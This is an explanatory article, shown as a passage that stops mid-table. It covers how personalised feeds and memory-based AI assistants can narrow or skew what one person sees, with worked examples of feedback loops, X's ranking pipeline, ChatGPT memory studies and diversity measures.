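# Filter Bubbles Around One Person: How Personalised Feeds and AI Assistants Narrow What Someone Sees

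## What a filter bubble around one person is

An individual filter bubble exists when personalisation leads a system to show one person a narrower range of material than they would otherwise see. Personalisation means using information about a person to decide what to show them. Social media feeds, video services, news sites and online shops all do this, as do AI assistants that keep information from earlier conversations.

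Suppose a nurse and her brother join the same video service on the same day. In the first week, the service shows each of them clips on about twenty topics. She watches a bit of everything, while he skips most of it and watches the clips on bicycle repair to the end. Two months later, her feed still covers eighteen topics and his covers five, three of them about bicycles, though neither of them has changed a setting. Whether the brother is in a filter bubble depends on how his feed compares with what he would have seen, or picked for himself, if the service had kept no record of him, not on how it compares with his sister's.

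The software behind such a feed is a recommender system. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, a May 2026 conceptual review by Albert, Leysen and colleagues, describes it as a personalised filter that leads users to the relevant items among a very large number of options. It uses both explicit preferences, such as a rating the service has asked for, and implicit ones. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, by Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, traces implicit preferences to behaviour such as clicks, purchases and site visits.

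An AI assistant with memory is a chatbot built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to write replies) that stores information from past conversations, such as the user's diet, job or politics, and uses it in later answers. A recommender ranks existing items, while an assistant composes its answer. The assistant still selects what to include, because an answer about restaurants or medical treatments can mention only a few of them. Choosing what to show the person, in a feed or in an answer, is called surfacing.

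### Narrowing and convergence

Personalisation can change what a person sees in two ways. In narrowing, the system shows a smaller range of topics or options than it did before, or than it shows when it cannot use information about the person (the unpersonalised baseline). In convergence, the material moves closer to the views the person has stated or the system has inferred.

The brother's feed narrowed without converging on one viewpoint, because bicycle repair isn't a contested issue. Suppose the reverse happens to the nurse after she posts a comment in favour of rent control. By the eighth week her feed covers as many topics as before, and housing has the same share of it, but nearly every clip on housing now argues for rent control. A count of topics would miss this change. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also separate narrowing from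 convergence. Their index of isolation combines how closely a user's exposure matches their beliefs with how diverse that exposure is.

A test case in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives a nonpolitical example of an assistant narrowing what someone sees. The stored profile describes a parent who likes high-protein food. The parent asks for fresh, healthy weekend dishes for a child who has started to like vegetables. The model, GPT-4.1, suggests chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, a vegetable omelette, beef salad, and edamame with carrots and shrimp. Every dish has added protein, and the many plain vegetable dishes are left out. In the benchmark, this counts as a "filter bubble" error. It differs from sycophancy, in which an answer agrees with, flatters or mirrors the user where candour or accuracy calls for something else. The five recipes don't flatter the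 parent, and may each be a reasonable suggestion for dinner.

A well-known anecdote from the activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", illustrates convergence. According to The Phoenix's *Eli Pariser talks about The Filter Bubble*, he had added conservatives as Facebook friends to get a mix of views. He clicked on links from liberal friends more often, and over time the ranking algorithm showed him fewer stories from the conservatives. This is one man's impression of his own feed, without a log to measure the shift, but it does show that recorded clicks can outweigh a stated wish for variety.

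### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea of news personalised for one reader is older than the worry about filter bubbles. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", in a passage reproduced on Elon University's *Less Is More* page. He called it the Daily Me and liked the prospect, suggesting that a reader might pay more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred. In a neighbouring passage, also in the Elon University collection, he described a Daily Us for Sunday afternoons, full of things the reader had never thought to look for. He proposed a knob that the reader could use to turn personalisation up or down, and a separate slider to move stories on public affairs from left to right. He wrote that these controls would alter the reader's window on the news "both in terms of its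 size and its editorial tone", which comes close to the difference between narrowing and convergence.

By 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein was describing the Daily Me as a problem for democracy. The abstract of Sunstein (2001), *Republic.com*, describes a reader who gets only sports highlights of their favourite teams, issues that interest them and opinion columns they already agree with.

Pariser was using the new term "filter bubble" by October 2010, in an interview with Parramore (2010), *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet*. He described it as a "personal ecosystem of information" that algorithms assemble based on inferences about who the person is. In an example that became famous, two of his friends had searched Google for "BP" that spring. One got links about investing in the company, and the other got information about the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico.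 His book *The Filter Bubble* was published in 2011.

The BP story is weak evidence, and its weakness matters for everything later written about the subject. It compares two people at one moment, so it does not show that either friend's results had become less varied than before, or were less varied than those Google would have given a stranger. It also doesn't fit convergence well, because both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the same part of the United States, according to the book's version, which *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) quotes.

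### Attempts at a definition

Bruns, a media scholar, complained that Pariser had largely failed to define "filter bubble" and had based the idea on anecdotes. Researchers who wanted to test for filter bubbles had to supply their own definitions, so a study that reported clear evidence and a study that reported none might have looked for different things. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists widely differing definitions. One is based on the omission of relevant voices from an information network, and another, Bruns's own, on a group of people who prefer to communicate with each other. Under Bruns's definition, a person alone with a feed could not be in a filter bubble.

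*A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (Dahlgren, 2021) makes nine counterarguments to the filter bubble thesis. The last is that "it is not clear what a filter bubble is", but the first is more useful and distinguishes two levels. At the technological or individual level, a person's choices affect what an algorithm recommends next, and the available content narrows. At the societal level, people stop meeting views that challenge them and politics polarises. Dahlgren considers the individual-level claim well founded but rather trivial, and the societal one interesting but speculative. He objects to writers who defend the individual-level claim when pressed and then go back to asserting the societal one. A filter bubble around one person belongs wholly to the individual level. It is also specific to one system, since, as Dahlgren points out, someone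 insulated on one site may still meet plenty of opposing material on other sites, on television or at work.

Whether the individual claim is as trivial as he thinks depends on how much narrowing there is, and measuring that requires a testable definition. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) tries to supply one. On its definition, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), someone is in a technological filter bubble when the items recommended to them become less diverse over time. The decrease may occur on any dimension of diversity, but it must result from choices by the parties with a stake in the recommendations. This settles several points that Pariser left open. The definition applies to a single user and concerns what the system recommends to them, and a difference between two users no longer counts as proof.

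Measuring only whether a feed's variety falls over time can still mislead. If a service narrowed a newcomer's feed within the first hour, later measurements would show little further decline. A feed may also lose variety for a month because of an election or a World Cup rather than personalisation. Comparing the feed with an unpersonalised baseline guards against both mistakes, so the definition of narrowing above allows either comparison.

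Four years later, researchers still did not agree on what to study as a filter bubble. Albert and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the 2022 definition, searched four databases for work published between 2011 and 2024, narrowed 961 hits to 116 relevant papers, and coded 40 of them in detail. They found that some researchers located the bubble in the items a system recommends, some in the items people click on or consume, and some in people's preferences, meaning whether they come to want a smaller range of things. One can narrow without another. A feed may narrow while its user ignores it and searches for other material, and a user may click on a narrower range of items in a feed that is as varied as ever. Here, the individual filter bubble is the first of the three, and clicks and preferences are possible causes and effects of it.

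### Echo chambers, and diversity of one or of many

People often use "echo chamber" as a synonym for "filter bubble". Areeb and colleagues treat the two terms as media scholars' and computer scientists' names for one phenomenon. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) instead use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, which may rise or fall, and "filter bubble" for a recommender's selection of limited content to show. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes the same distinction as one between reinforcement on the user's side and narrowing on the system's side.

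A man who has read the same weekly magazine for thirty years, and grows more convinced of its views every year, is in an echo chamber without any personalisation. The brother with the five-topic feed is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber if he cares no more about bicycles than he did in the first week. Where preferences do harden, Albert and colleagues attribute this mainly to the user in an echo chamber, who keeps returning to agreeable content or company, and mainly to the recommender in the corresponding kind of filter bubble. Other writers, including Bruns, reserve "echo chamber" for groups whose members connect with each other and exclude outsiders.

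People also confuse individual diversity, the range of what one person consumes, with collective diversity, the range of what all users consume together. If there are ten people and ten topics, and everyone follows all ten, both kinds of diversity are high. If each person instead follows only one topic, different from everyone else's, individual diversity falls to its minimum, but collective diversity is unchanged because the group still covers all ten topics. If everyone follows the same single topic, both are low.

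*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) quantifies a similar distinction. It places each item on a genre scale, then measures diversity within users as the variance of the genres each user consumes, averaged over all users, and diversity between users as the variance of users' average genres. Its "filter bubble effect" is diversity between users divided by diversity within them, so it grows when users' average genres move further apart and also when each user's range shrinks. The ratio suits questions about a population but can mislead about a single person. If everyone watches the same few blockbusters, users barely differ and the effect is weak, however little variety each of them gets. The paper calls this homogenisation. If personalisation caused it, each viewer could still be in an individual filter bubble.

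### A bubble with one person in it

Pariser thought the filter bubble was new partly because each person is alone in it. In *Cause for Concern*, Outlook Business' extract from his book, he compares it with a cable channel about golf. The channel is narrow, but its viewers share a frame of reference and know they are watching golf. Someone who turns on Fox News or picks up *The Nation* has also chosen a filter and can guess which way it leans. The user of a personalised feed has not chosen the criteria that filter it and cannot see them, and no one else sees the same feed.

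Nobody else sees the brother's selection, so his friends cannot tell him that the clips on local politics stopped in week five. They never knew he used to get them, and he has no second copy of the feed to check against. Pariser found the difference in the BP results only because he asked two people to run the same search. In a like-minded group, by contrast, a member who hears of a missing story elsewhere can tell the others, and an outsider can look at what the group reads and say what it lacks.

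Formal work on groups captures little of this. In *Logics of Filter Bubbles*, Li and Yan (2026) measure the distance between people's attitudes. They call a group a bubble if all its members are within a distance ε of each other and every outsider is farther than a larger distance η from every member. The members need not know one another, since a platform can send each of them a separate feed. A group of one automatically meets the first condition, because a person's distance from themselves is zero, so one person is in a bubble whenever everyone else's attitudes are farther than η from theirs. A person with ordinary opinions and a feed of five topics would not qualify, although this is exactly the case of narrowing without convergence.

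Dahlgren doubts that anyone is alone in a filter bubble. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which decides what to show each person based on the behaviour of many users, so material that other people have found keeps entering the individual's feed. He is right about individual items, since thousands of people may have watched any given clip in the brother's feed, and the brother can talk to them about it. But the combination of clips can still be unique to the brother, and what he misses depends on the whole combination.

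When text and video are generated, even a single item may have an audience of one. Sarkar's design fiction *Filter Babel* (2026) follows Maya, who loves a novelist nobody else has heard of because a system invented him for her. Maya's story is fictional, but assistants already write each answer for one reader. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the concern that such models mediate how people analyse and synthesise information as well as how they discover it, and that this may erode shared frames of reference. A feed's user can scroll further down, but the parent who received five high-protein recipes got no list of the dishes left out.

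### What the person would have chosen anyway

None of this establishes that personalisation narrows what someone sees by much, because people also specialise without it. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) describes a finding that even users who chose without recommendations behaved in ways consistent with filter bubbles, and that recommender systems can increase the diversity of what people consume. If so, a narrow feed should sometimes be compared with the even narrower range the person would have chosen without recommendations.

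Suppose that the brother, given a plain index of everything on the service, would have opened clips on four topics. His personalised feed has five. That is far fewer than the twenty topics in the unpersonalised feed, but one more than he would have chosen unaided. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first isolates what personalisation does to the selection. The second shows whether the selection leaves him with less than he would have found by himself, but it is much harder to carry out because his unaided choices can no longer be observed. His clicks are a poor substitute because, as Dahlgren notes, choices and preferences differ. An atheist may visit a religious website to collect counterarguments, and a record of the visit looks the same as a believer's. The evidence therefore has to show whether the system narrows the range beyond what the person would have chosen anyway.

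## How feeds and assistants learn what one person engages with

The video service decides what to show the brother next by using a log of what he did with earlier clips, because it cannot observe his preferences. An engagement signal is any recorded behaviour that a system treats as a sign of interest, such as a click, a like or time spent watching. His clicks shape the next feed, which limits what he can click on, and researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

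### From a click to the next feed

X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, has released code for its personalised For You feed, so outsiders can follow the loop through a real system. In documentation that dates from May 2026, X (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. The system fetches the user's recent engagement history (what they liked, replied to, shared and so on) and the list of accounts they follow.
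2. It gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. To find others, a model turns the user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. It does the same for posts from the whole platform and picks those nearest the user.
3. Filters remove posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.
4. For each remaining post, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying and lingering on the post, but also muting its author or reporting it.
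5. The system combines the estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts and shows those at the top.
6. The user's reactions join the engagement history, where the next request begins.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found that it chose from about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opened the feed.

The score is a weighted sum, Σ w × P(action), where P(action) is the estimated probability of an action and w is the weight X gives it. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

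Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while another has chances of 4 and 3 per cent. If a like counts as 1, the second post ranks higher whenever a reply counts as more than 3. Under weights reported in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.0. If someone likes photographs of Portugal and argues about parking in replies, the weights help determine which subject fills more of her feed.

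This score does not measure variety. X designed the ranking model so that one post cannot affect another's score, so the tenth post about bicycles scores as well as it would have alone. A later step lowers the scores of repeated authors, but no scoring step in the documentation does this for repeated topics, so posts by ten different cyclists can fill ten places. The 2025 code also applied a 0.75 multiplier to the scores of posts from accounts the viewer did not follow, although Bekavac and Mayer note that this was a default and that X may have used another value in practice.

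Some services now also keep a profile, which is a written description of their estimate of a person's interests. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google built for a video platform with billions of users. The method groups the videos a person has watched, discards groups with too few videos, and gives sample titles from the rest to a language model, which writes a short label for each interest. *RECAP* (2026) presents a similar method, tested on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, in which a language model revises a profile of limited size as new behaviour comes in.

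Google's researchers showed thousands of American users some videos they remembered watching, along with the label the model had written. More than 80 per cent said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71 per cent expressed strong interest in seeing more on the subject. So even an accurate description of what people have watched may not predict what they want to watch next.

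### Five topics and a taste that never changes

A feed can narrow even when its user's interests stay the same. Suppose a feed has 100 slots, five topics and one user, whose probability of clicking on a clip she is shown depends only on its topic and never changes: 30 per cent for cycling, 25 per cent for cookery, 20 per cent for travel, 15 per cent for football and 10 per cent for local politics. The first feed gives each topic 20 slots, so on average she clicks on 6 cycling clips, 5 on cookery, 4 on travel, 3 on football and 2 on politics.

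The service then gives each topic a share of the next feed equal to its share of the clicks. The second feed is therefore 30 per cent cycling and 10 per cent politics, which seems to reflect her taste fairly. In that feed, she clicks on 9 of the 30 cycling items and 1 of the 10 politics items. Cycling's 9 clicks are 40 per cent of the total of 22.5, so it gets 40 slots in the third feed.

| Rounds of updating | Cycling | Cookery | Travel | Football | Politics | Expected clicks per 100 slots |
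|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 22.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 27.8% | 17.8% | 10% | 4.4% | 24.4 |
| 3 | 49.1% | 28.4% | 14.5% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 25.8 |
| 5 | 63.7% | 25.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 27.5 |
| 10 | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 29.2 |

Each round multiplies a topic's share by its click probability, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. After n rounds, a topic with click probability p has a share of pⁿ divided by the sum of the nth powers of all five probabilities. Cycling has three times as many slots as politics after one round, nine times after two and 27 times after three, and its share of the feed approaches 100 per cent as the rounds continue.

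A click count depends on both how much a person likes a topic and how often the service showed it, but the service treats the whole count as a measure of liking. The feed narrows even if the person's tastes stay the same, though exposure may also change those tastes, which can speed up or slow down the narrowing.

Dividing clicks by showings removes the distortion. Nine clicks from 30 cycling clips give a rate of 0.30, and one click from ten politics clips gives 0.10, however many slots each topic had. If the service sets shares in proportion to these rates, the feed stays at 30/25/20/15/10 indefinitely. If it instead gives every slot to the topic with the highest rate, the second feed is all cycling. A service can therefore estimate her interests correctly and still narrow her feed, depending on how it turns those estimates into slots.

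A company that compared the three rules by expected clicks alone would choose the all-cycling feed, which has the least variety. That feed gets 30 clicks per 100 slots from the start, while click counts reach 29.2 after ten rounds and proportional shares stay at 22.5.

Real feeds that sort by predicted engagement resemble the winner-takes-all rule, but they make predictions about single posts, so a gripping clip of a council meeting can outrank a dull one about gear ratios. A profile written from someone's watch history behaves more like the click count. A topic that the service rarely shows gets few watches, so it may end up in one of the small groups that Google's method discards.

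### Learning only about what was shown

The example used average clicks, but actual clicks vary. If the user has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of 20 politics clips, there is a 12 per cent chance that she clicks on none of them. Under the click-count rule, politics then gets no slots in the second feed and, without slots, can never get the clicks it needs to return. The service cannot detect this error because its log doesn't cover clips it didn't show. Under winner-takes-all, the service may also drop her favourite topic, cycling, because cookery gets more clicks by luck in about 30 per cent of first feeds.

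The companies know about this gap in the data. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues, all at Google, explain that users respond only to what a system recommends, and that training on those responses confines users to a narrower set of content. Engineers on Facebook's video service describe the same risk in *PIE* (2023).

The usual remedy is exploration. To learn about the person's other interests, the system shows some items it does not expect to do best. The simplest method fills a small fraction of slots at random. More refined methods favour items whose appeal is uncertain, because the system learns more from a click or a skip on them. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, calls this "a controlled bit of informed randomness".

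Suppose the five-topic service reserves ten of every 100 slots and divides them equally among the topics, while the other 90 follow click counts. The feed settles at 76.8 per cent cycling, 10.6 cookery, 5.7 travel, 3.9 football and 3.0 politics. It is still narrow, but no topic disappears, so the service can detect if the user takes up football. This feed gets 2.3 fewer clicks per 100 slots than the all-cycling feed. Such losses are one reason exploration is hard to justify inside a company. Su and colleagues report that ordinary tests often find neutral or negative effects on engagement, while the benefits take longer to appear.

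Exploration does not necessarily widen what one person sees. On a short-video platform with billions of users, Su and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. The number of videos that received more than 100 positive interactions within a week rose by 119 per cent. But the system filled those slots with videos similar to what each user had already watched, so a cycling fan may only have been shown lesser-known cycling videos. The experiment showed that a wider range of videos found an audience across the platform, but it did not measure whether each user saw a wider range.

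The Google profile system is designed to broaden the range of topics each person sees. Its language model summarises a person's existing interests and proposes new topics related to each, and the service retrieves videos for both. In a live test, videos retrieved through the new topics appeared on users' screens 40.91 per cent less often than those retrieved through existing interests, but users were 13.6 per cent more likely to view them once they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking stage is poor at surfacing unfamiliar material. The higher viewing rate may also have arisen because only the strongest unfamiliar videos got past the ranking. The number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04 per cent, a statistically significant but very small change.

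### What an assistant writes to memory

A feed has to infer interests from clicks, but people tell an assistant about their work, health problems and holiday plans in full sentences. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, it was a list of saved facts that the model added to during conversations.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined such lists in records from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to research. Of the 2,050 memory entries, only 84, or 4 per cent, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without such a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words, so they may have missed some that were phrased differently, though probably too few to change the overall result.

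About 52 per cent of the entries contained psychological information, such as a goal, a feeling or a belief. A language model classified the entries, and its labels matched those of two researchers 93 per cent of the time on a sample. Of the psychological entries, 73 per cent recorded desires, which include preferences and aspirations, and 11 per cent recorded beliefs. So about 38 per cent of all entries concerned what a person wanted, and about 6 per cent concerned what they believed. In this sample of heavy users, mostly from Europe and the United States, entries that could narrow an answer were much more common than entries that could shift it towards the user's opinions.

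The entries were mostly faithful to the conversations. The paper describes 84 per cent of them as grounded in what users wrote, but this figure measures shared wording, and the comparison text includes earlier memory entries. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47 per cent. Some of the difference comes from earlier messages, but some may come from memories that build on other memories, in which case one bad inference could support the next.

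A language model that judged the entries by meaning rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana".

The saved list is now the older system. In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a version in which a background process draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, gives the example of a note about a July trip to Singapore, which the process changes to the past tense once the trip is over. The process can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct the summary, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT may use. The percentages that Dash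 and colleagues found may not hold for this version, because it doesn't need a particular moment in a conversation to trigger an entry.

### From memory to answer

ChatGPT searches a person's history for relevant details only when they are likely to improve the answer, and the model receives those details together with the question. Two people who type the same words can therefore get different answers from the same model.

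OpenAI's announcement includes two answers that show the effect of memory. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests a day around Marina Bay, a day in Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India, and a third day of nature or beaches. With memory, it draws on the user's interest in wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and preference for quiet dinners. It devotes a full day to wildlife parks, schedules breaks from the heat, and recommends skipping the beach resort of Sentosa. It puts the city's famous food halls last because the user dislikes cramped seating.

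The second plan is narrower than the unpersonalised one, and the user would probably like it better. It also lists what it leaves out and why, so the user can object. OpenAI chose this pair to advertise the feature. Only controlled tests can show how often memory improves an answer and how often it removes something the user would have wanted.

Memory can also affect which search results the model has to select from. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may use stored details to write the query. OpenAI gives the example of adding a location or a dietary preference to a restaurant search. If the query specifies vegetarian restaurants, the results may contain no others. Neither the model nor a user who inspects the answer can detect that omission.

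ChatGPT gives users partial ways to check what shaped a response. A panel called Sources may list the chats, files or memories that contributed, though it may not show every factor. In May 2026, when OpenAI made its default model draw on more personal context, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* described this kind of display as a response to users' unease about persistent memory. A temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting is more useful for detecting a filter bubble because users can ask the same question without memory and compare the answers, which is seldom as easy to do with a feed.

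An assistant has a feedback loop too, but it includes the person's questions. If the Singapore traveller asks three follow-up questions about photographing birds, those questions give ChatGPT more evidence that birds are a lasting interest. If the first plan had included Little India, some of the questions might have been about temples. But the traveller can change the subject at any time, while a feed's user has to wait for a new subject to appear or search for it.

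### Topics nobody asked about

That protection weakens when the assistant chooses the topics. In September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing for subscribers to its Pro plan. Every night, ChatGPT did research based on memory, past chats and the user's feedback, and prepared illustrated cards for the morning. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that an assistant which only answers questions "is limited by what you know to ask for". On this view, a briefing could widen what a person sees. One student who tried Pulse received information about Taiwanese trains that he said he would never have looked for.

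Pulse worked much like a small feed. Its signals included memory, thumbs up or down on individual cards, direct requests such as more news about tennis, connected apps, and current news, including subjects close to those the user had already explored. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes the aim as balancing personalisation and discovery. But suggesting nearby subjects is a cautious form of exploration, so a gardener who grows tomatoes is more likely to see a card about growing peppers than one about politics.

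The way Pulse handled cards also favoured familiar subjects. If the user saved a card or asked a follow-up question, it joined the chat history that Pulse consulted on later nights. Otherwise it disappeared after a day. A card that interested the user could therefore influence later briefings through both feedback and the chat history. OpenAI has published no record of briefing topics over time, so it is unknown whether people's briefings narrowed.

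OpenAI began to retire Pulse on 17 June 2026, the day of the announcement reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Its replacement, scheduled tasks, runs instructions at set times. Users who want a briefing like Pulse's can ask for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. They now decide whether to get a briefing and can specify its subject, but with an open request like this, ChatGPT still chooses what to include. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free users can also use scheduled tasks, so this kind of briefing is no longer limited to Pro subscribers. Some tasks appear without a request. For example, connecting a bank account may create a weekly update on the user's finances.

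Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts, reels and advertisements they see. At the time, more than a billion people used Meta AI each month. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, tracked the corresponding change in Instagram's privacy policy and found that Meta's AI also receives information from the company's other products. A question about hiking boots can lead to reels about hiking, and watching those reels can affect what the assistant says later. Dahlgren's point that a filter bubble belongs to a single system is less reassuring when several systems share data about the same person.

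### How a stated view gets in

Most of these signals concern subjects, but for convergence, the person's opinions must also affect the selection. The most direct way for this to happen is through an explicit instruction. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about themselves and how they want answers, or mention in a chat that they are vegetarian, which the memory feature can store.

Feeds now also accept written instructions. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page where users can read an AI-written summary of their inferred interests and type in what they want to see more or less of. Since June 2026, these choices have applied across Instagram's main feed, Reels and Explore. Meta's *User Control* lists this page and a similar feature, "Dear Algo", among its controls. The Instagram page is organised by topic and mentions nothing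 like the left-to-right slider Negroponte imagined, so it is better suited to correcting a narrow feed than a one-sided one.

A system can also infer someone's views from their behaviour without any concept of politics. If the nurse likes several posts in favour of rent control, a ranking model that has learned from people with similar histories will predict that she'll like the next one, without needing a label for her opinion or the post's. X's 2025 code contained a feature that labelled posts as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, scoring step or model input that used it. Removing such a label would therefore do nothing to stop convergence, which can arise from likes alone.

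The wording of a question can influence an assistant's answer. "Why does rent control help tenants?" presupposes that it does, while "What does rent control do?" is neutral. A stranger who asked the first question would probably also get an answer that favours rent control, so this effect is not personalisation, and a test of memory has to use the same wording in both conditions. But when memory is on, the wording can also affect later conversations. Suppose the nurse has to argue against rent control in a debate and asks for the best case in favour so that she can prepare. ChatGPT could record that she supports rent control, just as it recorded a liking for Nirvana after a request for similar bands. Its later answers about housing would then reflect an opinion she has never held.

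## How narrowing and convergence are measured

To find out whether a feed has narrowed, a researcher records what it shows, sorts the items into topics and summarises the topic shares as a number. The researcher's choices at each step can affect whether the same record counts as evidence of a filter bubble.

### Measures of range

Let pᵢ be the share of a feed that goes to topic i. Researchers commonly use these measures:

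- The number of topics covered, N, counts every topic with a share above zero. Dividing N by the number of topics available gives a coverage rate.
- The share of the largest topic is the highest pᵢ.
- Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures in bits how evenly the feed divides its slots among topics.
- Normalised entropy, H ÷ log₂ N, compares a person's entropy with the maximum possible for the number of topics that person met.
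- The effective number of topics, 2 to the power of H, is the number of equally common topics that would produce the same entropy.

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to identify the topic of a randomly chosen item, if they asked the questions in the most efficient order. With eight equally common topics, they would need three questions.

In the five-topic example, the shares after one round of updating were 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The entropy is therefore 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.25 × 2.00 + 0.20 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32, or 2.23 bits. The same calculation for the other rounds gives:

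| Rounds of updating | Topics covered | Largest topic | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Effective topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20% | 2.32 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 30% | 2.23 | 0.96 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 2.02 | 0.87 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 49% | 1.78 | 0.77 | 3.4 |

The topic count stays the same, even though politics has dropped from 20 slots in 100 to fewer than two. Entropy falls by 23 per cent and the effective number of topics by 31 per cent. After ten rounds, the feed has 1.6 effective topics.

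The effective number is easier to interpret than entropy, which is on a logarithmic scale. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) compares a community of eight equally common species with a community of sixteen. The larger community is intuitively twice as diverse, and its effective number is twice as large, at 16 compared with 8. Its entropy is only a third larger, at 4.0 bits compared with 3.0.

Jost also gives a general formula, (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which a higher q gives more weight to common categories. Setting q to 0 gives the number of topics, which is 5 for the feed after three rounds. Letting q approach 1 gives the effective number in the table, 3.4. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is 2.0 for this feed. A low q is better for detecting the loss of rare topics, and a high q is better for detecting whether a single topic is taking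 over.

Normalised entropy can hide narrowing. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used it because people who watch more videos tend to meet more categories, which makes heavy and light users hard to compare. But it measures each person's entropy relative to the maximum possible for the number of categories that person met. If someone's feed goes from twenty equal topics to two, normalised entropy is 1.00 both times, even though the effective number of topics drops from 20 to 2.

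### What to count, and for whom

An individual filter bubble concerns what the system shows, but many records cover only what people opened or watched. Li and colleagues had both kinds of data for the Chinese app Kuaishou, and found that the videos people watched were less varied than those they were shown. *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2024) used a similar year-long dataset but left out videos that users had skipped immediately. Those videos may have been the system's attempts to broaden the feed.

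Whether a study counts only what people open or also what they are shown can change its result. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which some Washington Post readers, chosen at random, got AI answers above their ordinary search results. The range of topics per reader did not differ significantly between the groups when the researchers counted only the articles people opened, but when they also counted the displayed answers, the average effective number of topics was 5.55 with AI answers and 4.58 without them.

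The amount of material matters too. If a feed draws equally on twenty topics, someone who sees ten clips will meet about eight of the topics on average, while someone who sees fifty will meet about eighteen. A person who cuts down on screen time can therefore appear to be in a shrinking bubble. The remedy is to compare equal numbers of items. Lee and colleagues picked two items at random for each reader and still found a gap of 0.96 effective topics, almost the same as before. (Their method can assign one article to several topics, so two items can cover more than two.)

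Averages across users can also mislead when people start or stop using the type of content being measured. Suppose five of ten people listen to podcasts, with an entropy of 1 bit each, and the other five listen to none and count as zero. The average is 0.5 bits. If a new recommender gets all ten to listen, with an entropy of 0.8 bits each, the average rises to 0.8 bits even though the original listeners now hear a narrower range. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), which reports an experiment on Spotify, warns of this problem and gives separate results for people who would have listened anyway.

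### How the choice of categories decides the result

Every measure so far depends on a list of topics. Suppose a feed of 100 clips gives 25 each to sport, food, travel and news. In the first week, each topic is split equally among five subtopics. Sport, for example, covers football, tennis, cycling, swimming and athletics. By the eighth week, each topic still gets 25 clips, but all the sport is cycling, all the food is baking, all the travel is Portugal and all the news is about the local council.

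| Categories used | Effective topics, week 1 | Effective topics, week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad topics | 4 | 4 |
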